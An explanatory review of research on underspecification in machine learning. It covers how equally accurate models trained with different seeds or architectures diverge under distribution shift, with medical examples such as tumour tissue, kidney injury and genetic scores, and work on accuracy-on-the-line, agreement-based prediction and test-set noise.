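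Thin slices of tissue are almost transparent, so laboratories dye them before scanning. The usual dyes turn cell nuclei purple and most of the rest pink, but the exact shades depend on the dye, how long the tissue sits in it, and the scanner. Tumours often have large, tightly packed nuclei, so a patch with a lot of purple is more likely to contain cancer. A model could learn to label any patch that is dark enough purple as a tumour. That rule might work well at the training hospitals but label healthy tissue as cancer at a hospital that stains more darkly. A model that learned the shape and arrangement of the cells would be less affected. Miller and colleagues attribute most of the shift in this dataset to differences in staining and imaging.

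They trained many kinds of image network and some random-feature models, using various seeds. Among models with 95% accuracy on patches from the familiar hospitals, accuracy on patches from the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to about 95%.

These models differ in more than their random seed, so their range is not directly comparable with the spread among the ten copies of the retina model. The range still matters to a developer who tries several architectures and keeps the most accurate. The choice of architecture is part of that developer's pipeline, and results from the familiar hospitals provide almost no basis for making it.

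Miller and colleagues checked whether random variation between training runs caused the scatter. They rescaled each model's accuracies, plotted accuracy at the new hospital against accuracy at the familiar ones, and fitted a straight line. The line's R² is the share of the variation in accuracy at the new hospital that accuracy at the familiar ones accounts for. They then trained each model ten times and fitted the line again using each model's average accuracies.

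| How the models were trained | R², single runs | R², average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| With random colour changes | 0.77 | 0.95 |

If differences between seeds are independent, averaging ten runs cuts the variance due to the seed to a tenth. If the seed had caused all the scatter among models trained from scratch, the unexplained share would have fallen from 60% to about 13%. It stayed at about 60%, so most of the scatter came from lasting differences between the types of model.

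The third row shows the effect of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the data. Here the copies had random colour changes meant to imitate the differences between hospitals. These changes make the exact shade an unreliable cue, so a predictor that depends on it makes more mistakes during training. Average accuracy at the new hospital rose considerably and the scatter shrank, although individual runs still varied a lot. This time, averaging removed most of the remaining variation. The unexplained share fell from 23% to 5%, close to the 3% we would expect if the seed had caused all of it. Augmentation had removed much of the difference between architectures, leaving the random seed as the main source of the variation that remained.

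Miller and colleagues note that all the models trained with colour changes were fairly accurate at the familiar hospitals, so it is unclear whether the close fit would extend to less accurate models.

The point at which training stopped also strongly affected how well ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy at the new hospital. When Miller and colleagues stopped each run according to its accuracy on held-out data from the familiar hospitals, without the colour changes, the R² of the averaged results rose from 0.39 to 0.77. Stopping according to accuracy on separate data from outside the training distribution gave an R² of only 0.46. The researchers do not know why.

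The main weakness is that all the patches from the new hospital come from just ten slides. Patches from the same slide share the same piece of tissue, so a model that misreads the colour of one slide may get thousands of patches wrong together. Miller and colleagues tested the effect of having few originals by repeatedly altering ordinary photographs of cats and aeroplanes to make test sets of 10,000 images. Accuracy was much harder to predict when there were few originals, and the R² of the fit rose from 0.66 to 0.94 as they used more. Making the training images similar to one another had much less effect.

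A model that scored 50% on these ten slides failed on them. But ten slides are too few for us to be confident that the same models would rank best and worst on other slides from that hospital, let alone on slides from a different one.

### Kidney injury and the hospital clock

It is hard to tell which cue a model has used in an image, but with hospital records researchers can test this by changing one entry at a time. D'Amour and colleagues did this with a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. Its data came from over 700,000 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, with each day's events grouped into six-hour blocks.

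These records describe the patient's body and the hospital's routine. Doctors diagnose kidney injury from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Most patients have it measured in the morning as part of a broad set of tests. Staff who are worried about a patient may order a smaller set at another time of day. A creatinine test at midnight is therefore a sign that staff are worried, whatever its result. Using that sign can improve a model's predictions at the hospitals in the data, but it may cause errors at a hospital with different rounds or staffing.

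D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 recurrent networks, which read a patient's record in time order, to predict kidney injury. They used three designs of the network's basic unit and trained each with five random seeds. They scored the networks by the area under the precision-recall curve, adjusted for how rare kidney injury is. This score is higher when a model catches more real cases and raises fewer false alarms. On ordinary test data, the 15 networks scored between 34.59 and 36.61.

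D'Amour and colleagues ran two stress tests. In the first, they moved every event in a patient's record by the same number of hours, which changed the time of day but not the order or spacing of events. In the second, they also deleted blood tests that doctors do not need to diagnose kidney injury. A network that relied only on the patient's physiology should give nearly the same predictions as before.

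The networks did not all react to these changes the same way, but their overall scores are weak evidence for this. The scores already cover a range of about two points on ordinary records, and the preprint's appendix gives spreads of only 1.47 and 1.74 points under the two changes. Some of the variation may also come from differences in design, since the 15 networks include three designs.

The individual decisions are more informative. D'Amour and colleagues compared two networks of the same design that differed only in their random seed. For each patient at each point in time, they recorded whether altering the time of day and the blood tests changed the network's decision about whether to raise an alarm. The two networks differed in how many decisions changed, and the changes were mostly for different patients or times. If both networks had learned the same rule about the time of day, the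 alterations should have changed many of the same decisions.

This comparison needs a baseline, such as how often the two networks disagree on unaltered records. Alterations most easily change predictions close to the alarm threshold, and the two networks may place different patients there even if they rely equally on the time of day. The baseline would help distinguish this explanation from a real difference in reliance. Deleting blood tests may also remove medical information, because a test that isn't needed for the diagnosis can still show how ill a patient is. Shifting the time is less likely to do this, and deleting the time of day from the inputs is an obvious thing to try.

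D'Amour and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the networks use the hospital's routine, and suggestive evidence that the seed affects how the networks use it. They did not test the networks on records from a hospital with a different routine, so the harm in practice remains unmeasured.

### A thousand genetic scores for eye pressure

The genetic experiment involves no neural network and no random seed. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants:

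score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_k x_k.

Each x is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and each w is the variant's estimated effect. The trait was pressure inside the eye; high pressure raises the risk of glaucoma. The data came from UK Biobank, a large collection of health and genetic information from volunteers in Britain.

People tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so nearby variants often occur in the same people. When one variant affects eye pressure, its neighbours predict eye pressure too, and the data may not show which of them is the cause. Geneticists commonly group highly correlated variants into clusters and put one variant from each cluster into the score. Any variant in the cluster would predict eye pressure about equally well in the population that supplied the data.

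The choice between correlated variants can matter when a score is used in another population. Suppose one variant has a real effect and the score uses a neighbour instead. If the correlation between the two is ρ, the neighbour captures a share ρ² of the variation that the causal variant would explain. With a correlation of 0.98 in the original population, it captures 96%, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. Populations with different ancestry have different patterns of shared inheritance, so the correlation elsewhere might be only 0.6. The neighbour would then capture 36%, while a score that included the causal variant would lose nothing.

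D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores by choosing different representatives from the clusters. The scores performed about equally well on British participants. Across the scores, performance on these participants had a correlation of only 0.135 with performance on participants the researchers classed as non-British.

Squaring this gives 0.018, so the scores' performance among British participants accounted for less than 2% of the variation in their performance among non-British participants. By the same calculation as for the 50 ImageNet copies, the score that did best among British participants would be expected to do only 0.135 × 3.2 ≈ 0.4 standard deviations better than average in the non-British group. It would then beat about two-thirds of the other scores, whereas a randomly chosen score would beat half on average.

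Sampling noise probably lowers the correlation somewhat. The 1,000 scores perform so similarly among British participants that their ranking depends partly on who was in the test group. The experiment also covers only one trait, and "non-British" combines people of many ancestries, so a score that works well for the whole group could still work badly for people of some ancestries.

Of the paper's four medical experiments, this one has the clearest mechanism. The equally good solutions come from a known ambiguity in the data, and the calculation above shows why they behave differently in another population. The problem affects even a simple weighted sum, so switching to a simpler kind of model would not be enough to avoid it.

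### Repeated training in recent studies

Medical researchers call a test on patients or sites outside the original data an external validation. D'Amour and Heller point out that guidelines for reporting medical studies have long covered it, and that approval of a medical device involves further checks. Their image pipelines were research precursors validated only on random held-out data, so the results provide little evidence about products that have passed those checks. However, an external validation usually covers one trained copy of a model. A hospital that installs that exact copy has direct evidence about it, but the evidence does not automatically apply to a copy the developer trains later.

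Recent medical studies sometimes repeat the training. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) reports on four pretrained image models fine-tuned for chest X-rays, first with one seed and then with three more. All the comparisons used the same 3,000 test images. Across the repeat seeds, the standard deviation of the AUC was at most 0.001 for X-WIN and RadJEPA, 0.006 for I-JEPA, and 0.014 for CheXWorld.

CheXWorld and RadJEPA both scored 0.616 on the first seed. Over the three new seeds, CheXWorld's average was 0.579, while RadJEPA's hardly changed. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the choice of seed was enough to make a clearly weaker model look equal to another. X-WIN and RadJEPA were stable across seeds, which shows that a large seed effect is not inevitable in medical imaging.

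Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, worked out what such variation means for claims that one medical model is better than another. They collected standard deviations between seeds from earlier studies of tasks such as outlining tumours and detecting cancer. These ranged from 0.002 to 0.024, and they took 0.01 as typical. For tasks where the model outlines a structure in an image, they added the seeds' contribution to the usual uncertainty about the difference between models A and B:

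total variance = variance from the finite test set + δ_A² + δ_B².

Each δ is the standard deviation between seeds for one of the models. A larger test set shrinks the first term but does not change the δ terms. If both are 0.01, the uncertainty never falls below √(0.01² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.014. If model A is one point ahead after a single training run each, B still has about a 24% chance of being better on average, however many patients the researchers test. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that, with this much variation, a model must lead by more than three points for researchers to be confident that it is better.

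Their result comes from a simulation based on spreads from test sets of 16 to 188 cases. They expect overall variation to be smaller on larger test sets, although it may stay large within particular patient groups, and they call for a large experiment to measure it.

The most informative design would train several copies of a model and test all of them at an unfamiliar site. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) comes close to this for retinal photographs. It trained its models with three seeds and compared the results on 656 images from the original source, where the standard deviation in accuracy was between 0.2 and 0.7 percentage points. It also tested on external datasets, but with only one of the seeds. Running the existing models from the other two seeds on the external images would have shown whether their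 results stayed as close together on unfamiliar data.

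## The case that accuracy under shift follows ordinary accuracy

Retraining experiments compare models that are equally good on ordinary data. Developers also compare weak models with strong ones, and the held-out score is far more informative for that. In most of the shifts Miller and colleagues studied, a model's accuracy on new data lay close to a line determined by its ordinary accuracy. They reported the wide scatter on tumour tissue as an exception.

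If this holds generally, a developer who wants accuracy in deployment can get much of it by raising the held-out score, and can predict how much accuracy a model will lose when conditions change.

### Three thousand models near a line

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data and on data from a shifted source, then plotted one against the other, with one point per training run.

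They plotted both accuracies on the probit scale, which replaces a percentage with the point on a bell curve that has that percentage of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches the ends, so a rise from 98% to 99% covers about eleven times the distance of a rise from 50% to 51%. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a straight-line trend would bend on the ordinary scale, and straight lines fit the data substantially better after the conversion.

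Many of the models were trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten categories. Other researchers had built two new test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, by following the original collection process as closely as they could.

| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same categories, from ImageNet photographs | 949 | 0.991 |
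| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite result is the most useful for judging deployment because the new images are unaltered and come from later years. The wildlife result is much weaker than the others, although Miller and colleagues include it among their linear trends. Among models trained from scratch, ordinary accuracy leaves almost half the variation in accuracy under shift unexplained.

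Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more data mostly moved it along the line. On a second re-creation of CIFAR-10, the models stayed on the same line even when trained on as little as 1% of the training set.

The models usually did worse on the new data, but by a predictable amount. Earlier theory had only limited the gap between accuracy on the original and new data, based on how much the two populations differ. Under such a limit, models with equal held-out scores could still differ widely on the new data. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for shifts such as CIFAR-10.1, ImageNet-V2 and the satellite images, every model trained in the standard way lies within one percentage point of a fixed curve relating the two accuracies. They describe their experiments as evidence for this, not proof.

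They report several exceptions besides the tumour tissue. Adding Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel by an independent random amount, cut the R² on CIFAR-10 to 0.44. Splitting the wildlife photographs differently into training and test data also weakened the trend. Networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line when fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, but without fine-tuning they lost less accuracy on the new images than the line predicted.

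### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model as a partial explanation. Two classes form bell-shaped clouds of points in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with a standard deviation of σ in every direction. A classifier separates them with a flat boundary. Let m be the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary, in standard deviations. The classifier's accuracy is the share of a bell curve that lies below m, so m is the probit of its accuracy.

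A shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the width of the clouds by γ. It also moves each centre a distance β along a random direction, one forwards and the other backwards. The new accuracy is then

probit(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × m + (β/(γσ)) × cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the random direction and the line perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The term with m is the same straight line for every classifier. In their simulation its slope was 0.7, which turns an accuracy of 90% into about 82%, and 99% into about 95%.

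The cos φ term differs between classifiers and produces the scatter. Two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so cos φ is typically about 1/√d. If β/(γσ) is 0.5, the scatter is about 0.05 on the probit scale in 100 dimensions and about 0.0016 in 100,000.

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their line can disappear if someone who knows the models chooses the shift, as D'Amour and colleagues did with their random-feature models.

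Most real changes fall between a random shift and one chosen to harm a particular model. A laboratory doesn't choose its dye to harm a classifier, but a new dye changes the colours in the images, and some classifiers rely on colour much more than others. The direction of the shift is then related to what the models have learned, so the argument for a small cos φ no longer applies.

Miller and colleagues tested one prediction of the theory, that noise preserves the line if it has the same covariance as the data, meaning the same pattern of pixels varying together. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, while ordinary Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently. When the researchers gave the noise the covariance of CIFAR-10 images, the R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. That is good evidence that covariance matters for this shift. It doesn't explain the tumour tissue results,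 and the theorem covers only linear classifiers on idealised data.

### A close fit with room for large differences

An R² of 0.99 seems to conflict with the large differences between retrained copies of one model. Most of the conflict disappears once we consider how widely the models in each experiment vary. R² compares the scatter around the line with the total variation:

R² = 1 − (variance around the line / total variance of accuracy on the new data).

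Suppose a large collection of models averages about 80% accuracy on new data, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale. About two-thirds of the models then score between 63% and 91%. An R² of 0.99 leaves 1% of the variance unexplained, so the residual standard deviation is √0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05. Near 80% accuracy, one unit on the probit scale corresponds to about 28 percentage points, so 0.05 is about 1.4 points. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 models with the same held-out score would typically differ by about six points on the new data.

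The table uses the same line and scatter but compares models that are closer in accuracy. It assumes that the line has a slope of 1 and that the models are about 80% accurate.

| Standard deviation of held-out accuracy | Scatter around the line | R² |
|---|---|---|
| About 14 points | 1.4 points | 0.99 |
| 1 point | 1.4 points | 0.34 |
| 0.1 points | 1.4 points | 0.005 |

The last row has the same spread in held-out accuracy as the 50 ImageNet copies. The line fits the wider collection almost perfectly, but among models this similar, the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift would be only about 0.07, an effect statisticians call restriction of range.

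The calculation can also start from the scatter and give R². The copies' accuracy on heavily pixelated photographs had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, which near 50% accuracy is about 0.06 on the probit scale. If a collection of weak and strong models with a total spread of 0.5 on that scale had the same scatter around its trend line, its R² would still be about 0.986. The collection's points would fall close to the line, but a developer who picked one of the 50 copies by its held-out score would still be almost guessing which did best on the pixelated photographs.

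The held-out score therefore helps someone choose between a model at 80% and one at 90%, as long as the new data is of a kind for which the line holds. It is of little help in choosing among copies that differ by a tenth of a percentage point, as a team does when it retrains its model every month.

Average accuracy also doesn't show which cases a model gets wrong. Miller and colleagues cite earlier work by Taori and others that found a linear trend on ObjectNet, the set of unusual photographs on which pairs of ResNet-50 copies gave different labels about half the time. A company that needs only an average can rely on the trend there, but the trend doesn't help someone who needs to know how the model will label a particular photograph, or how it will perform for a small group of users whose results barely affect the average.

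### Using agreement to find the line

To draw the line for a new shift, a developer needs the right answers for some of the new data, and these may be expensive or unavailable. In *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), Baek and colleagues measured how often pairs of independently trained networks give the same answer, on ordinary data and on new data. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement tends to follow nearly the same one. Measuring agreement doesn't require the right answers, so a developer can fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy on the new data.

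For example, suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of held-out cases and 80% of new ones, and a weaker pair agrees on 80% and 68%. On the probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.85 and an intercept of about −0.25. For a model with 85% held-out accuracy, which is 1.04 on the probit scale, the line gives 0.63, or a predicted accuracy of about 74% on the new data. A real application would fit the line to many pairs.

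*Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* shows that the pattern also arises in linear classifiers, so it isn't peculiar to deep networks. The match between agreement and accuracy is still only an observed regularity, and it can fail. If every copy of the mushroom classifier had learned to use the cloth, then with the cloths swapped, the copies would agree on every photograph and be wrong about all of them.

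The method may also fail for lightly fine-tuned copies of one large pretrained model, because the copies may not differ enough. If they all keep the checkpoint's mistakes, their agreement will make them look more accurate than they are. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* examines this problem and develops ways to apply the method to such models.

### When higher ordinary accuracy predicts worse results

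The methods above assume that a model that does better on ordinary data will do no worse on new data. Teney, Lin and colleagues found cases where it does worse (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, 2023).

The mushroom example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the gills and cap identify the species correctly 80% of the time, in the collector's photographs and in new ones. The cloth is right with probability p in the collection and q in the new photographs. If a model follows the cloth in a randomly chosen share w of cases and the mushroom itself in the rest, then

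held-out accuracy = 0.80 + (p − 0.80) × w,

new accuracy = 0.80 + (q − 0.80) × w.

If p is 0.95 and q is 0.90, relying more on the cloth raises both accuracies, so the models form a line that slopes upwards. If p is 0.95 and q is 0.50, relying more on the cloth raises held-out accuracy but lowers accuracy on the new photographs, so the line slopes downwards. If p is 0.80, every model has the same held-out accuracy while accuracy on the new photographs varies, so the points form a vertical line.

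Teney and colleagues interpret vertical lines as underspecification. They call the downward slope "misspecification", which corresponds to a structural failure.

Their main experiment used the tumour-tissue data. They took ten networks that differed in their pretraining seed, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten seeds for one to ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 models. They also trained 24,000 others with a penalty that pushed models trained together to rely on different features.

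Among the ordinary models, further training tended to raise accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lower it at the new one. The models trained with the penalty covered a wider range and showed more clearly that accuracy at the new hospital first rose with ordinary accuracy, then fell. The decline was clearer for some pretraining seeds than for others, and the new hospital's data comes from only ten slides, so the exact shape of the curve is quite uncertain.

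Teney and colleagues then plotted only the ordinary models with ten passes of training, combining all the pretraining seeds. The decline disappeared and the points formed a vertical line. They argue that earlier studies missed inverse correlations because they sampled too few kinds of model, often after discarding any with a lower held-out score. Their example is a benchmark whose creators tuned every method for held-out accuracy, obtained 98–99% for all of them, and reported no correlation with accuracy on new data. Teney and colleagues write that such a design shows only "a thin vertical slice" of the plot.

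They found inverse correlations in four of five further datasets. One was Waterbirds, where the result is unsurprising because the designers pasted birds onto backgrounds and reversed the usual pairing in the test data. In a more informative example, a small BERT model had to sort research abstracts into 172 subject categories and was then tested on new abstracts from a different period. Nobody had designed that shift to mislead a model, yet models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to be less accurate on the new period, both across training runs and across methods.

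These results show that inverse correlations also occur outside artificial examples, though Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common they are. To take advantage of one, a developer also needs some evidence about the new data, because a held-out test alone can't show when further training has begun to reduce accuracy on that data.

### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shifts

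If models with higher ordinary accuracy also score higher on a benchmark's shifted data, shortcuts may do little damage, or the benchmark may contain few cases where they would. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on a shortcut, and show that this pattern disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still show the pattern, so they consider those datasets unsuitable for testing whether a model avoids shortcuts.

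This criticism doesn't refute the satellite result. Someone who classifies satellite images wants to know how a model will do on images from later years, and a dataset of later images is an appropriate test of that, whether or not it exposes shortcuts. But the result isn't evidence that the model has learned the right features, or that its accuracy will remain predictable after a different kind of change.

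A benchmark's average can also hide a group of examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, wrote a program that searches the new data for such a group. They chose the examples using some of their models, then checked whether the pattern held for models not used in the search.

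They trained 1,800 models to recognise chest X-rays with no abnormal finding, using data from several hospital systems, and tested them on 71,433 images from another. The two accuracies had a correlation of 0.86 across all the test images, but −0.60 on a group of 55,000. That group was about 77% of the total, the largest share they found in any dataset. In a set of wildlife photographs, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a group of about 1,000. This group contained partly hidden animals and infrared photographs, while the excluded images looked more like the training data, with animals in the centre of the frame in daylight.

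In a benchmark that tests models on sketches, the largest group with a clearly negative correlation made up only 6% of the images. Random groups of images in the study still had a strong positive correlation, and groups of the most frequently misclassified images had a weak positive one, so general difficulty doesn't explain the negative correlations.

How can 77% of the images show a negative trend when the whole set shows a positive one? Suppose that one model scores ten points higher than another on ordinary data, one point lower on the group of 77%, and 30 points higher on the remaining 23%. Its overall accuracy on the new data is higher by

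0.77 × (−1) + 0.23 × 30 ≈ 6 points.

These numbers are invented, but they show why the size of the loss matters. A correlation of −0.60 measures how consistently the better models do worse on the group, not how much worse they do. The program also searched for images that produce a negative correlation, so a hospital can't infer from the group's size how often its own patients will resemble those in the group. The wording became more cautious between versions of the paper. In the preprint's abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation is "often" a product of combining different examples, but in the published abstract they write that it "can be".

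The linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift is most likely to fail when new conditions change what a shortcut indicates. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* argues that a shift reveals whether a model depends on a non-causal cue only if the shift reverses the cue or weakens its signal enough. It finds no strong positive correlation between the two accuracies on benchmarks where the cue reverses. The HANS sentences are a language example, because word overlap in them no longer indicates that one sentence implies another. The relationship can also fail under noise unlike the variation in the training data, or under a shift designed to defeat particular models. Under very severe shifts, no model does well, and a higher held-out score brings almost no benefit.

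Methods that predict accuracy without labels have trouble with some of the same changes. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested a range of them and found that they failed where the mix of groups in the data changed and a strong shortcut linked group to label. When it tested five of the methods separately on each of seven object categories, which removed the shortcut, they worked. Of the five, the method based on agreement between models ranked models most accurately in five of the seven categories, with rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.92 across all seven.

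## The case that differences between training runs are mostly measurement noise

Even equally accurate copies of a model usually get slightly different scores on a finite test set, because they make some of their mistakes on different examples. Keller Jordan argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* that this accounts for most of the variation between runs of ordinary image classifiers. The paper's original 2023 title called that variation "harmless and inevitable".

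If Jordan is right, a developer who retrains a model many times and keeps the best-scoring copy gains almost nothing. Small differences in the copies' scores may also not be evidence that they differ in quality.

### Lucky seeds on half a test set

Jordan trained a small image network on CIFAR-10, with 60,000 runs at each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. For most of the benchmark's history, the two leading methods have been less than a point apart, so a lucky random seed could be mistaken for a record-setting method.

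To test whether the highest-scoring copies were really better, Jordan split the test photographs into two halves of 5,000. A better model should do well on both. If scores follow a bell curve, the top quarter of copies on one half would score about 0.26 points above average there, but they scored only 0.02 points above average on the other half. The best copy on the first half did no better than average on the second.

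This holds only for copies trained to convergence, the point where further training brings little improvement. After four passes, copies that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other, so some really were better.

### Subtracting the noise

The same pattern appears in individual photographs. Of the fully trained copies, 36.2% classified one test photograph correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 ≈ 22.0% of copies would get both right, and 21.8% did. In only five of nearly 50 million pairs of test photographs, this share differed from the one expected under independence by more than two percentage points.

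With independent errors, a copy's score behaves like the average of n biased coin flips, one per photograph. Let εᵢ be the share of copies that get photograph i wrong. Then

variance from independent errors = (1/n²) × [ε₁(1 − ε₁) + … + εₙ(1 − εₙ)].

A photograph adds the most to the predicted variation when it divides the copies evenly, and nothing when every copy gets it right or every copy gets it wrong. For the fully trained copies, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149.

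A copy that was better overall would get extra photographs right throughout the test set, so its errors on different photographs would be correlated. Correlated errors make the scores vary more than the coin flips do, and Jordan uses the excess to estimate how much the copies' accuracy varies on the whole population:

true variance ≈ n/(n − 1) × (observed variance − variance from independent errors).

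The rounded figures above give a true standard deviation of √(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.034 points (Jordan reports 0.033), so only about a twentieth of the observed variance is real. After four passes of training, the estimated true standard deviation is 0.52 points and the observed one is 0.56, so nearly all of that spread is real.

Estimating the true variance between training runs takes many runs when that variance is small. With ten runs, the observed variance is typically off by nearly half its value, an error that would hide real differences between runs if they made up only a twentieth of the observed variance.

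### A rule for two-class tests

For two-class tasks, Jordan also derives a rule that predicts the noise from the error rate alone. The rule assumes that the copies are calibrated as a group, meaning, for example, that if 30% of copies call each case in a set positive, 30% of those cases are positive.

Take the cases that a share q of copies call positive. By assumption, a share q of them really are positive, and 1 − q of the copies get those wrong. The remaining 1 − q are negative, and q of the copies get those wrong. The average error rate on these cases is therefore 2q(1 − q). The variance of a single coin flip is q(1 − q), exactly half of that. If the copies' true accuracies hardly differ, averaging over n test cases gives

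variance of test accuracy ≈ error rate / (2n).

With 10% error on 10,000 cases, the standard deviation is √(0.10/20,000), or 0.22 points. The retina study had 287 photographs from the new camera, and at the same error rate a test of that size has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The best and worst of ten equally accurate copies would typically score 0.7 points apart on the large test and four points apart on the small one.

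Jordan checked the rule on 511 two-class tasks, made by dividing CIFAR-10's ten categories into two groups in every possible way. The predictions fitted the observed spreads with an R² of 0.996. The textbook binomial formula, error × (1 − error)/n, overestimated them because it assumes a new set of test cases for each run. Jordan tested every copy on the same cases, and the easy cases were mostly the same for all of them. When Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues redrew the data for each run in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the binomial formula fitted reasonably well.

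The rule doesn't transfer directly to the retina study, because that study measured AUC, which is not an average over single images. The ten retina models may also not be calibrated as a group on photographs from an unfamiliar camera. Jordan's estimator doesn't require calibration, so researchers could apply it to the models' accuracy at a fixed threshold, though ten models would give only a rough estimate. For the skin models, D'Amour and colleagues used permutation tests to check for sampling noise.

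For k classes, Jordan proves that under the same calibration assumption the variance is at least error/(kn). For the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned, with three classes, about 16% error and 9,815 held-out pairs, the standard deviation from noise would be at least 0.23 points. At that level, the best and worst of 100 equally accurate copies would be about 1.2 points apart, which matches the range McCoy and colleagues observed. The copies may therefore have had practically the same accuracy on the training distribution. That would make their disagreement about "the doctor visited the lawyer" a clearer case of underspecification, because differences in overall quality couldn't explain it.

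### Real differences where the data have shifted

Jordan also trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet, and estimated their true spread on five test sets.

| Test set | Estimated true standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary test | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of that test | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions | 0.179 |
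| ImageNet-R, art and other renditions | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

On ordinary photographs the observed standard deviation was 0.118 points, and most of that was noise. The true spread on sketches is over seven times the true spread on photographs. Jordan calculates that 50 copies will on average include a pair whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point. It is therefore fair to call the variation "harmless" only for average accuracy on familiar data.

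Jordan doesn't know why the true spread grows under shift, but cites a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. In this theory, the model's behaviour depends more on its starting weights when new inputs lie outside the range of the training data. For example, if a feature never appears in a linear model's training data, training doesn't adjust that feature's weight, so it stays at its starting value, much as D did in the epidemic fit.

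Among the 1,000 copies, ordinary accuracy explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy on sketches. That figure is low partly because of noise. Only about (0.034/0.118)² ≈ 8% of the variance in the ordinary scores comes from real differences between the copies, so even a perfect relationship between the true accuracies would give an R² of about 0.08. But a developer sees only the noisy score and can't use it to find the copy that handles sketches best. Accuracy on ObjectNet predicted sketch accuracy no better. The only pair of test sets with an R² above 0.01 was ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, at 0.14, and both contain many sketch-like images.

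Noise from independent errors can't explain the larger spreads in the earlier experiments. Because ε(1 − ε) is never more than ¼, such errors can't produce a standard deviation above 0.5/√n. For the 50,000 pixelated ImageNet photographs, that limit is 0.22 points, but the 50 copies of ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. McCoy and colleagues' copies had a standard deviation of 17 points on sentences with subject and object swapped, which independent errors could produce only if the test had at most about eight sentence pairs.

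### Unstable fine-tuning of BERT

Real differences between training runs can have a less interesting cause than underspecification. Fine-tuning sometimes fails, especially with BERT-large, the larger of the two standard versions of BERT. The language experiments in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* used a BERT of this size, with 340 million weights.

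Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) examined these failures in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*. With the recipe BERT's developers recommended, 25 fine-tuning runs on a small inference dataset called RTE averaged 50.9% accuracy, below the 53% from always choosing the more common answer, although the best run reached 67.5%. In the failed runs, the gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight, almost vanished in the network's lower layers. Those layers then hardly changed, and the model never learned the task.

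Other researchers had blamed the failed runs on small datasets. Mosbach and colleagues cut three larger datasets to 1,000 examples and saw more failures, but almost all of the increase disappeared when they trained for as many steps as on the full data. Their remedy is to make smaller updates at the start of training and 20 passes through the data instead of three. On RTE, this raised the average to 67.3% and reduced the standard deviation from 4.5 points to 2.7. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the standard deviation fell from 25.6 to 1.8.

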